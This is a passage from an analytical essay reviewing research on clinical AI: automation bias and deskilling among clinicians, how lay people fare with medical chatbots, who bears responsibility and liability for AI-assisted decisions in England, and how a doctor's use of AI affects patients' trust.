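Several experiments have tested what clinicians do when software gives them bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

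These results demonstrate automation bias, but they do not show that the radiologists would have done better without the software, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Anyone who follows good advice will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and the harm depends on how often that happens. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggestions wrong far more often than those of real products.

An eye-tracking study does include that comparison. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, chosen to include many errors by the software, both with and without its prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the software. If software missed 15 out of 100 cancers, then at these rates a reader would find about 11 of the 15 alone and about 6 with the software. The software would have to help her find at least five more of the other 85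 cancers to make up for this. A missing alert can therefore mislead a reader as much as a wrong one, but software that helps enough with other cancers could still be worth using despite the bias.

An AI's errors can still mislead clinicians who have been trained in AI. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training could consult a language model about six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped.

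In one experiment, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they thought the same wrong advice came from AI or from a human expert. Hanhart and Zohar mention a study in which dermatologists accepted a decision aid's advice more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. Clinicians need this ability to override an algorithm successfully.

This ability can also depend on the task. In Lebovitz's study of three radiology departments, radiologists questioned the algorithm's output only in the department where they had other evidence to examine. Lebovitz calls the unquestioning acceptance or dismissal in the other two "unengaged augmentation". In the invented example, a clinician scores 900 by always accepting the algorithm's answer and 800 by always dismissing it, so only one who investigates disagreements can hope to score more than 900. Lebovitz's study was observational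 and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show that the department that questioned the algorithm made better diagnoses. But it suggests that a hospital gains little from giving clinicians the right to override software if they have nothing to check it against.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians who can override software well today may lose the ability if they rely on it for long enough. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the kinds of patients or in the season could explain some of the fall.

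A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
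| **Inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases for either group, so the endoscopists apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

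Both studies may be right. In Poland, the endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while in Norway they had stopped. Hanhart and Zohar suggest that the software affects how closely endoscopists look while it remains part of their routine. They also worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees who always have AI never learn to work without it. The Norwegian endoscopists had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so their results don't show whether this happens.

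Loss of skill makes deference look more justified over time. If the clinician in the example became worse at spotting the algorithm's errors and was right in only 30 of the 100 cases it got wrong, the best possible score would fall from 960 to 930. She would then have less reason to override it, and so would get less practice judging for herself. Lange thinks his view reduces this risk because clinicians must stay alert for exceptions. That seems optimistic, since under his rule they would still defer in ordinary cases, and watching for exceptions may not give them enough practice at diagnosis.

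### Patients alone with a chatbot

If the more accurate source deserves deference, a patient might reasonably skip the clinician and ask a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about someone with symptoms, then said what kind of care the person needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

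When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

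The models' advantage disappeared in their conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, the models still mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds of the time or more, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

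The 94.9% figure therefore measures how well a model does with a complete description written by doctors, which no patient at home has. The same caution applies to GPT-4's 92% in the trial with physicians. A clinician helps partly by asking questions and examining the patient to find out which facts matter, and she can do this well even if she should then accept the software's answer. However, Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with web searches rather than with doctors, so their study doesn't show how much a clinician would have added.

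Other reviews report similar results, though they mostly concern the software's own answers. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%, so the ranges overlapped. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both rated only 31% of its 94 answers correct. In a 2026 comparison of six chatbots answering questions about chronic cough, accuracy averaged about 80%, but the answers left out important clinical information.

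Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and people now use much more capable models. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation could close much of the gap. But when they replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, so developers will have to test newer chatbots with real people to find out whether they help patients.

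## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI

A physician who defers to an accurate algorithm will sometimes harm a patient because the algorithm is wrong. Suppose it had labelled the man's mole "benign", his physician had accepted the label, and a year later he had a melanoma that had spread. He may want to know whose fault it is, even though his physician followed a tool with a better record than her own, the company had tested it properly, and the hospital had bought it on good evidence.

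### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be fairly to blame when an algorithm's error causes harm, because the people involved could neither understand nor foresee the error. They call this a responsibility gap. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) discusses the version that Andreas Matthias put forward in 2004, which relies on two conditions that philosophers usually set for responsibility. A person must have known what might happen, or been in a position to know, and must have had enough power to influence it. The software cannot take the blame, and the physician seems to fail both conditions because she cannot follow the algorithm's steps. Matthias argued that the developers fail them too, because a learning machine can change its own rules while people are using it.

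Matthias's point about developers applies poorly to most current medical products, which stop learning once regulators clear them. His medical example is hypothetical software for diagnosing lung cancer that misses few cancers but raises many false alarms, which lead to worry, expense and unnecessary treatment. He thinks nobody is responsible for these harms. But if the developers built the software to favour false alarms over missed cancers, they chose that trade-off and can be asked to defend it. They can estimate how many patients will get a false alarm, even if they can't predict which ones.

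Giubilini also separates being to blame for a harm from being answerable for it, which means owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology. He adopts Maximilian Kiener's view that you are answerable for a harm if you helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own should still apologise to the family and explain what happened, because drivers have an obligation not to hit people. But if you open a door and break a vase that someone has left behind it, you owe no explanation, because you had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

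On this account, the physician is answerable for the missed melanoma because she has a professional obligation to protect her patient and contributed to the harm by relying on the algorithm. She might have a good explanation, for example that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than she does. Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap, partly because people who choose to use an opaque tool can be asked to account for that choice. Benjamin Lang and colleagues reply that the physician's explanation assumes what it needs to prove. An algorithm may be more accurate than she is and still not accurate enough to meet her duty of care. Perhaps the patient was owed a longer examination or a second opinion. If so, Giubilini observes, the failure may lie with the health system that did not provide the time and money.

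Answerability therefore closes part of the gap. The physician can explain why she relied on the algorithm, but not why it missed this melanoma, and her apology will not prevent it from missing the next one. When DERM discharges a patient without a clinician's review, no physician has accepted its label. Giubilini sets such cases aside, though he suggests that similar questions arise about the health system. The hospital seems the natural place to start looking for responsibility, because it decided to let the software discharge patients.

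### The MRI comparison

Durán and Jongsma argue that physicians can be responsible for the results of algorithms they do not understand. They point out that physicians already use MRI scanners whose inner workings they cannot fully explain, and that people hold them responsible for this use, including for mistakes the scanners cause. In their view, physicians have enough control over the scanners, and understand enough about how they work, to be responsible. Radiologists' training is consistent with this view, since a standard list of the skills trainees need does not include explaining how an MRI scanner produces its images (Sand, Durán and Jongsma 2021, *Responsibility beyond design*).

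A scanner produces an image for a radiologist to interpret, whereas a diagnostic algorithm produces the diagnosis itself. *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) explains the difference with two kinds of evidence. If you see rain falling, you have first-order evidence that it is raining. If a friend tells you it rained, you have higher-order evidence, because you are assuming that she had evidence of her own. An MRI image is first-order evidence. An algorithm's label "melanoma" is more like the opinion of a colleague who refuses to give reasons. A physician who disagrees can point to the mole's regular border, but the only support for the algorithm's label is its success rate.

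This difference is real, but physicians may still be able to answer for verdicts, since medicine already uses many of them, such as laboratory potassium readings and automated readings of heart tracings. A blood test is therefore a better comparison than an MRI scan. Physicians can reasonably answer for acting on blood tests partly because they know how the tests go wrong. For example, red blood cells that burst in the tube make the potassium reading too high, and a physician who gets a surprising result can repeat the test.

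An algorithm's mistakes are harder to predict. Herrmann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a dragonfly for a manhole cover and gave that answer a probability of 99%. They argue that a physician can usually tell when a case is difficult for her, but not when it is difficult for the algorithm. If so, she doesn't know when to be cautious about relying on its success rate. In two studies, people predicted some of a classifier's mistakes, but Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this would hold in medicine, partly because those studies used such different kinds of images.

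Clinicians can still learn some of an algorithm's weaknesses, such as poor performance on blurred photographs or on skin types that were rare in its training data, but this knowledge may not last. Véliz and colleagues compare black boxes with aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone understood how it worked. They point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change. The next software update could make a physician's knowledge of an algorithm's mistakes out of date, through no fault of hers.

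The MRI comparison shows that a physician can be responsible for using a machine without understanding its inner workings, but not that she knows enough about an algorithm's failures to be responsible for all of them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes a similar view, that responsibility generally stays with the treating clinician unless the technology has a fault she could not have foreseen or discovered. If the photograph of the man's mole was blurred and the instructions warned against blurred photographs, the physician should have known better. But it is hard to see what she did wrong if the photograph was sharp and the case was ordinary.

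### The duty to prevent harm

So far, the question has been who answers for harm that has already happened. Sand and colleagues call this backward-looking responsibility, and they think the debate about medical AI has concentrated on it too much. They are more interested in forward-looking responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. Writing about AI that reads medical images, they argue that physicians should:

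- judge whether an output is plausible, given the procedure and the data that went in;
- know what kind of data the system uses, how good it is, and where it falls short;
- notice when their own skills are declining, and keep practising;
- remember that a system trained to find one disease will not find others;
- watch for changes in the system's accuracy, which could result from an update or from hacking;
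- tell patients how uncertain the results are.

None of this requires physicians to follow an algorithm's inner steps. In their reply to commentators, Durán and Jongsma agree that expecting physicians to double as programmers would be too demanding. Sand and colleagues want medical schools and hospitals to teach these skills as they teach other parts of the job. Trainees may perform a task unsupervised only after their supervisors have seen them do it well, usually more than once. A hospital could apply the same rule to each new algorithm.

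The duties are sensible, but some are easier to fulfil than others. Sand and colleagues' example of an implausible output is a diagnosis of prostate cancer from a brain scan, an error any physician would notice. The dangerous errors are plausible ones, such as the label "benign" on a malignant mole that looks harmless. Knowing how the system was trained would help a physician only if she also knew which of her patients it was likely to misjudge.

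The hospital and the developer are much better placed than one physician to monitor accuracy, which requires collecting results from many clinicians and comparing them with biopsies and cancer registries. One physician sees few melanomas and may never hear about a cancer that another hospital diagnoses a year later. Her part is to report the errors she finds.

Clinicians may struggle to meet the duty to notice their own loss of skill, because people who are getting worse at something are often poor judges of it. The duty also doesn't cover skills that trainees never acquired. Große (2026) recalls in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box* that, when she was a medical student, a cardiologist told her that hers might be among the last generations to learn properly how to listen to the heart with a stethoscope. If medical schools stop teaching this because software does it well, it would be unfair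 to blame individual doctors for failing to catch the software's mistakes. Those who set the curriculum would bear at least part of the responsibility.

*Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a review that draws on 187 studies, divides responsibility among professionals, institutions and the wider system, and applies it before and after harm occurs. This is more realistic than a list of duties for physicians alone. But when many parties share responsibility, each can end up expecting another to act, so a hospital would still need to name the person who checks the software's results each month.

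### Clinicians as liability sinks

A more serious objection is that rules which keep physicians responsible may only determine who gets blamed. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, a piece of metal that draws heat away from a machine. She absorbs liability for the software's recommendations although she had no part in designing it and cannot see how it works. This position is also called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

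Lawton and colleagues give the example of software that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment when she is right. Yet they report that under NHS guidance in England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Companies also have a reason to leave the decision to the clinician, because software that only supports her is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that diagnoses.

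Lawton and colleagues see the same problem in cars. In many collisions involving Teslas, the Autopilot system handed back control less than a second before the first impact, too late for anyone to respond. They think the driver would probably still be liable in the UK. But some of the 58 articles that Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* use self-driving cars to argue that physicians remain responsible when they use AI, just as drivers remain responsible for using such cars. The comparison supports this conclusion only if the driver has time to take over.

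In 2026 a report by the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, warned that clinicians could be accused of negligence if they reject a correct AI output and could become the obvious target for a claim if they follow a wrong one, according to the GP magazine Pulse. The patent and trade mark firm Marks & Clerk says the report's concerns also cover software that takes notes and sorts patients by urgency, as well as software that recommends treatment.

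In the invented example of 1,000 cases, a clinician who always follows the algorithm gives 60 patients the wrong answer although her own first opinion was right. If she always overrules it, 160 patients get the wrong answer although the algorithm was right. Following it is the better policy, but a court considers one patient at a time. Under either policy, each of these patients can show that the clinician or the algorithm had the right answer and she didn't act on it.

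Blame also affects clinicians outside court. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in a serious error can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and may even die by suicide. Some cope by working out what went wrong and changing how they practise. If nobody can explain the error, they may learn only to avoid the software, which would be bad if the software helps most patients.

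But the objection has limits. A physician who doubts a label can often order a biopsy or ask a colleague, so she is less helpless than a driver with under a second to react. She would also have less reason to look carefully if developers bore all the liability. The main reason for holding her responsible is that she may be the last person who can stop an error from reaching the patient. Schuitmaker and colleagues found much weaker reasons in the literature, including that physicians want to stay in control and that the profession would be less enjoyable without responsibility. Most writers who discussed the question thought physicians should remain responsible, but a minority would divide liability by how much control each party has.

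The clinician's responsibility could also be fairer if the software made predictions instead of recommending a treatment such as insulin. It could predict the patient's blood results or risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the choice to the patient and clinician. It would then be more like an MRI scanner, which provides information for a decision. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for such decisions, although someone would still have to answer for inaccurate predictions.

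### Who is liable in England

A patient in England who has suffered harm after a decision made with AI can, in principle, sue several parties. Lawton and colleagues explain why the clinician is the easiest target:

| Defendant | What the patient must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician** | She was negligent | Fewest difficulties, and less evidence needed |
| **Hospital, as her employer** | She was negligent in work closely connected to her job | Depends on proving her fault first |
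| **Hospital, for its own failings** | It failed in its own duty, for instance by not training staff | Harder to establish than a claim against the clinician |
| **Developer** | The product was defective and caused the harm | Costly expert evidence, and software alone may not count as a product |

The hospital usually pays when an employee is negligent, under a rule called vicarious liability. This protects the clinician's savings but not her reputation, because the court must find her at fault before the hospital has to pay. One standard for judging fault is the Bolam test, which says a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. While few doctors use a piece of software, the test could favour a doctor who overrules it, because ignoring its advice is normal practice. Once most doctors follow the software, a doctor who doesn't may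 find it harder to show that responsible colleagues would have done the same.

Older rules limit claims against developers. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 seems to exclude software supplied without hardware. It also assesses whether a product was defective when the company supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. A clinician who has lost a negligence case can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but must show that the developer is also liable for the harm, and the software contract may rule out such claims.

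The Medical Protection Society wants the government to change the law so that developers, manufacturers and suppliers share responsibility. Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham propose that clinicians and developers pay into a common insurance scheme that covers harm from AI. This would help patients whose injuries nobody could have foreseen, since they would not have to identify the one party at fault. But if every developer paid the same premium, careful companies would subsidize careless ones, so premiums would need to reflect how often each product causes harm.

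A more radical idea is to treat the AI as a member of the clinical team, so that whoever "employs" it answers for its conduct as a hospital answers for a nurse's. Courts would then have to decide what standard to hold the AI to. Lawton and colleagues point out that a developer who objects to the standard of a reasonable clinician is in effect admitting that its product gives worse advice than a clinician would. This is a good argument for holding software to at least that standard when it replaces a clinician's judgement. It is less convincing for software that only adds a second opinion, because a second opinion can help even if it is less accurate than the clinician's.

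### When it is fair to hold the clinician responsible

These arguments suggest four conditions for holding a clinician responsible for a decision made with AI, and who should answer for it when a condition is not met.

A clinician needs to know where the software works and where it fails. If a developer knows that its diabetes software is less accurate for some ethnic groups and doesn't say so, the developer should answer for the resulting errors. If the developer tells the hospital but the hospital doesn't tell its staff, the hospital should answer for them.

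The radiologist also needs time. Schuitmaker and colleagues note that many authors expect AI to free physicians to talk to patients, but that it will save time only if physicians don't have to recheck its results. A hospital therefore cannot use software to halve the time allowed for each scan and then blame the radiologist for not examining every scan as thoroughly as before. If it wants to save the time, it should accept responsibility for the errors that a full reading would have caught.

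Physicians who are allowed to override the software also need a practical way to act on their own judgment. A physician who may reject the label "benign" but cannot get a biopsy approved has very little authority. Herrmann and colleagues add that the person who makes the final decision is not necessarily responsible for every aspect of it, especially when an algorithm has influenced them. If a hospital's protocol tells staff to follow the software unless they can prove it wrong, the people who wrote the protocol share responsibility for what happens when staff comply.

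Finally, the physician should not be penalized for reasonable dissent. If managers count every override against her, she will learn to agree with the software even when she has good reason not to. Courts and employers should judge her decision by what she knew at the time, even if the software later proved right. She can defend rejecting a label because the photograph is blurred, but not because she dislikes computers. The same protection should cover reasonable agreement with the software, or she will order tests that patients do not need to avoid blame.

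All four conditions could be met and the man's melanoma could still go undetected because the algorithm made an error that nobody had reason to expect. Blaming his physician would then be unfair, but he would still need treatment, compensation and an account of what happened. She can tell him why she relied on the label. The hospital can check whether the software has missed cancers in other patients, and the developer can investigate and correct the fault. Lang and colleagues similarly propose that the parties jointly take responsibility for harms that none of them is to blame for. To help patients, this arrangement has to be in place before the harm occurs, because afterwards each party has a financial reason to say that someone else is responsible.

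## Whether using AI raises or lowers patients' trust in clinicians

Ganapini predicts that a patient will think more highly of a physician who tells him she relied on an algorithm, provided the AI is good. Most of the experiments suggest that he will think less of her, although the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on what the AI does and when the physician consults it.

### Doctors who say they use AI

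In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. Some participants saw a version that did not mention AI. Others saw one in which the doctor used AI for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment. They then rated the doctor from 1 to 5:

| | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
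|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| **Trustworthiness** | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| **Empathy** | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| **Willingness to book** | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, and the ratings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of use. Reis and colleagues call the effects relatively small. The gap in trustworthiness is about 0.3 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from the group that read nothing about AI and one from a group that did, the first would rate the doctor as more trustworthy in roughly 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

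The result for administration is the strangest, because software that handles a doctor's paperwork doesn't make her worse at medicine, though people might reasonably worry about privacy or about spending less time with her. The lower rating for competence looks more like a general dislike of AI than a judgement about her skill. The reaction also predates current AI. In 2007, Hal Arkes and colleagues found that people thought less of a physician's diagnostic ability if she used a computerised decision aid.

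*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports an experiment that asked 1,762 US adults in June 2024 about "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to seek Doctor M's help averaged 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used AI moderately and about 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. This drop was larger than in the advertisement experiment, where willingness to book fell from 0.65 to between 0.54 and 0.58 on the same scale. Trust in Doctor M, both as a person and as a professional, also fell. The aversion to AI use was similar across age, gender, education and political party.

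The descriptions used ChatGPT as their example of AI, which may explain part of the difference. Readers could have pictured a doctor typing symptoms into a public chatbot, and it would be reasonable to trust that doctor less than one who used software tested for the purpose.

Intention to seek help was highest, at 0.63, when participants read that Doctor M did not use AI. People who read nothing about AI may have suspected that the doctor used some anyway, or the statement may have made participants see the absence of AI as a merit. Either way, the size of the penalty for using AI depends on whether researchers compare it with a doctor who is said not to use AI or with one described without any mention of it.

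Chen and Cui also found a smaller gap among people who often use AI themselves. The penalty might therefore shrink as AI becomes more familiar. But nobody in the study was assigned to use AI, and people who already liked it may have used it more.

### What the AI does, and when the doctor looks

Neither experiment told participants much about how the doctor worked with the software. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) varied how the doctor used AI in two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants. Each participant imagined four visits to an unfamiliar eye doctor, for diabetic eye screening, a detached retina, a check of future health risks and a glaucoma follow-up. The doctor worked without AI, with "descriptive" AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or with "diagnostic" AI that also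 suggested a diagnosis. The doctor made the final decision in every version.

The second experiment also varied the timing. The doctor either looked at the AI's output together with the images, or first made and stated her own assessment. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decisions, first experiment | Trust in the decisions, second experiment | Willingness to follow the advice, second experiment |
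|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| **Descriptive AI, with the images** | 5.37 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| **Descriptive AI, after her own assessment** | not tested | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| **Diagnostic AI, with the images** | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| **Diagnostic AI, after her own assessment** | not tested | 5.35 | 5.67 |

In both experiments, participants trusted the decisions less when the doctor saw an AI's suggested diagnosis along with the images than when she used descriptive AI or no AI. They also thought her less trustworthy and less likely to consider their individual circumstances. When she made her own judgment first, the difference between diagnostic and descriptive AI was no longer significant.

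Willingness to follow the advice changed less. In the first experiment, it did not differ significantly between any of the groups (5.55 without AI, 5.62 with descriptive AI and 5.42 with diagnostic AI). In the second, it was significantly lower for diagnostic AI seen with the images than for descriptive AI, but not lower than without AI. However, all four imagined visits ended with a worrying finding that called for action, and people may follow such advice as a precaution, whatever they think of the doctor. A patient's trust would be tested more if his physician said that his mole was harmless and that software had given the same result, because he would have to decide whether to stop worrying.

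The second experiment best supports Ganapini's prediction. Trust in the decisions was significantly higher with descriptive AI than without AI, by about a third of a point. But in the first experiment, the gain was only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. Her prediction is also about the doctor, and ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness rose less, from 5.28 to 5.51. Schaffernak and colleagues do not report that difference as significant.

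Participants' comments help explain the pattern. Many worried that a wrong AI suggestion would sway the doctor, and several wanted her to settle on her own opinion before seeing the AI's. These concerns reflect a real risk, given the evidence of automation bias and the greater value of an independent opinion. It is harder to argue that participants who trusted a doctor less for automating her paperwork were also responding to a real risk.

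But having the clinician judge before consulting the AI may reassure patients more than it helps them. In the Everett trial, clinicians benefited from a language model whether they used it before or after making their own judgment. Patients also usually have only their doctor's word that she judged first, whereas participants in the experiment read it as a stated fact.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey of 524 US adults, in which 62.8% put most trust in a physician who diagnosed a complex case using only her own expertise. Another 26.7% preferred a physician who judged first and then consulted AI, and 7.8% preferred AI first with a physician checking it. These results need not contradict the finding about timing, because the respondents compared the options side by side and had to say which they trusted most, while each German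 participant saw only one way of working. Someone can prefer a doctor without AI and still trust a doctor who uses it as a second opinion almost as much. The worry about over-reliance was widespread in this survey, with 81.1% very or extremely concerned that future physicians would depend too heavily on AI.

### Telling patients how good the AI is

Ganapini's prediction is about good AI, but none of the experiments described so far told participants whether the software was good. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) did so in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a choice experiment with 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility would photograph the rash, and AI would give an initial diagnosis. Participants saw six pairs of such visits, chose one visit from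 each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

The visits varied at random in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had vetted the AI and what data it was trained on. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a visit. A clinician's presence raised that chance by 18.4 percentage points, so people chose roughly 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Approval by the FDA and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, each added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. Training data that represented the US population added 11.9 points compared with no information about the data.

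Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's accuracy mattered more than anything else, including the clinician. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, people were 19.1 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI matched a general practitioner, 24.8 points if it matched a specialist and 32.5 points if it was better than a specialist. The conclusion depends on that baseline, because few people would want AI that does worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points, which is less than the clinician's presence added.

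Interviews about a real tool also suggest that patients care about accuracy. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* draws on 40 interviews with patients and physicians about an algorithm that predicts survival with an implanted heart pump. Consistent with computational reliabilism, the interviewees' trust depended mainly on whether the algorithm's estimates were accurate and valid, and they asked more about its training data than about how it computed its results.

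The choice experiment doesn't test Ganapini's prediction, because every visit involved AI and participants rated their trust in the diagnosis, not in the clinician. A direct test would describe the same doctor without AI, with AI of unknown quality and with AI that outperforms specialists, and ask people to rate their trust in her each time. If she scored highest with the AI that outperforms specialists, Ganapini would be right about good AI, even though mentioning AI usually lowers trust in a doctor somewhat.

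### Patients who know their doctors

Doctor M, the German eye doctors and the doctors in the advertisement were all strangers, so a line or two about AI made up much of what participants knew about them. Brendan would know far more about Dr Smith, whom he has been seeing for 15 years.

Patients who talk about their own doctors are much less troubled by AI. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, held online discussions with 42 US patients about tools such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs. Participants generally said their opinion of their provider would not change if the provider used AI. Many took the use of AI as a good sign that a physician was keeping up to date. One participant was often surprised to have read something a clinician had not, and expected to think more highly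 of a provider who used such software, depending on its purpose. Another said trust came from years of personal contact and the doctor's knowledge of the patient's history.

Most of these patients would not think worse of a physician who disagreed with the AI, and some would think better of her for not just deferring to it. Others would want a second opinion. One participant found a single disagreement reassuring but said repeated disagreements would be a concern, because they would suggest a problem with the physician, the AI or both. This is sensible, since a single disagreement is weak evidence of which one is less reliable.

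In Germany, Gundlack, Negash and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, heard similar views from 35 patients, 31 of whom described their relationship with their GP as good or very good. Most did not expect AI to change the relationship, or thought it could enrich it, as long as they kept personal contact with the doctor. A 74-year-old compared AI to a scalpel, one more tool for the doctor to use. But participants feared that busy staff would sign off the software's results without checking them. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes interviews with ten Danish patients who trusted their GPs highly and accepted AI as support but not as a replacement.

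These studies are small, and their participants may not be typical. The American participants came from a registry of research volunteers, and 19 of the 42 had a master's degree or a doctorate. Their discussions took place in October and November 2022, and most of the German groups met around the same time, so few participants can have been thinking of a doctor who consults a chatbot. People also don't always predict their own reactions well. Someone who says AI would make no difference might still give a lower rating to a doctor who mentions it, and only an experiment would show this.

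Patients with an actual diagnosis are more divided. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège about software that helps decide whether a man needs a biopsy. Of these men, 45.1% were willing to have such tools used in their own care, 45.1% were unsure, and 9.8% were unwilling. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, the most common serious concern was losing human contact. In interviews, patients placed their trust in the physician, whom they expected to explain the software's results and take responsibility for them. They also found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by physicians.

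In another survey, *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, 122 of 130 patients, most of them over 65, agreed that they would be comfortable with AI helping to interpret their prostate biopsy but would want to know that a pathologist was responsible for the final report. The statement combines two claims, which makes the figure weaker evidence of comfort with AI. A patient who was uneasy about AI but felt strongly about the pathologist might well have agreed with it.

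### Patients who consult AI themselves

Many patients now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before or after they see a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China who had done this. They then surveyed 546 others there who had both consulted AI about symptoms and seen a health professional in the previous six months.

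Most interviewees said that AI had strengthened their trust in physicians, or at least left it intact. Sometimes it did so by confirming a diagnosis. One patient with lasting stomach pain suspected a much-discussed virus, but both the AI and the physician attributed the pain to recent eating habits, and the patient then trusted the physician more. AI also helped people understand what a doctor had said in a short consultation. Once they knew the reasons for a treatment, some became less suspicious that their doctors were prescribing it unnecessarily.

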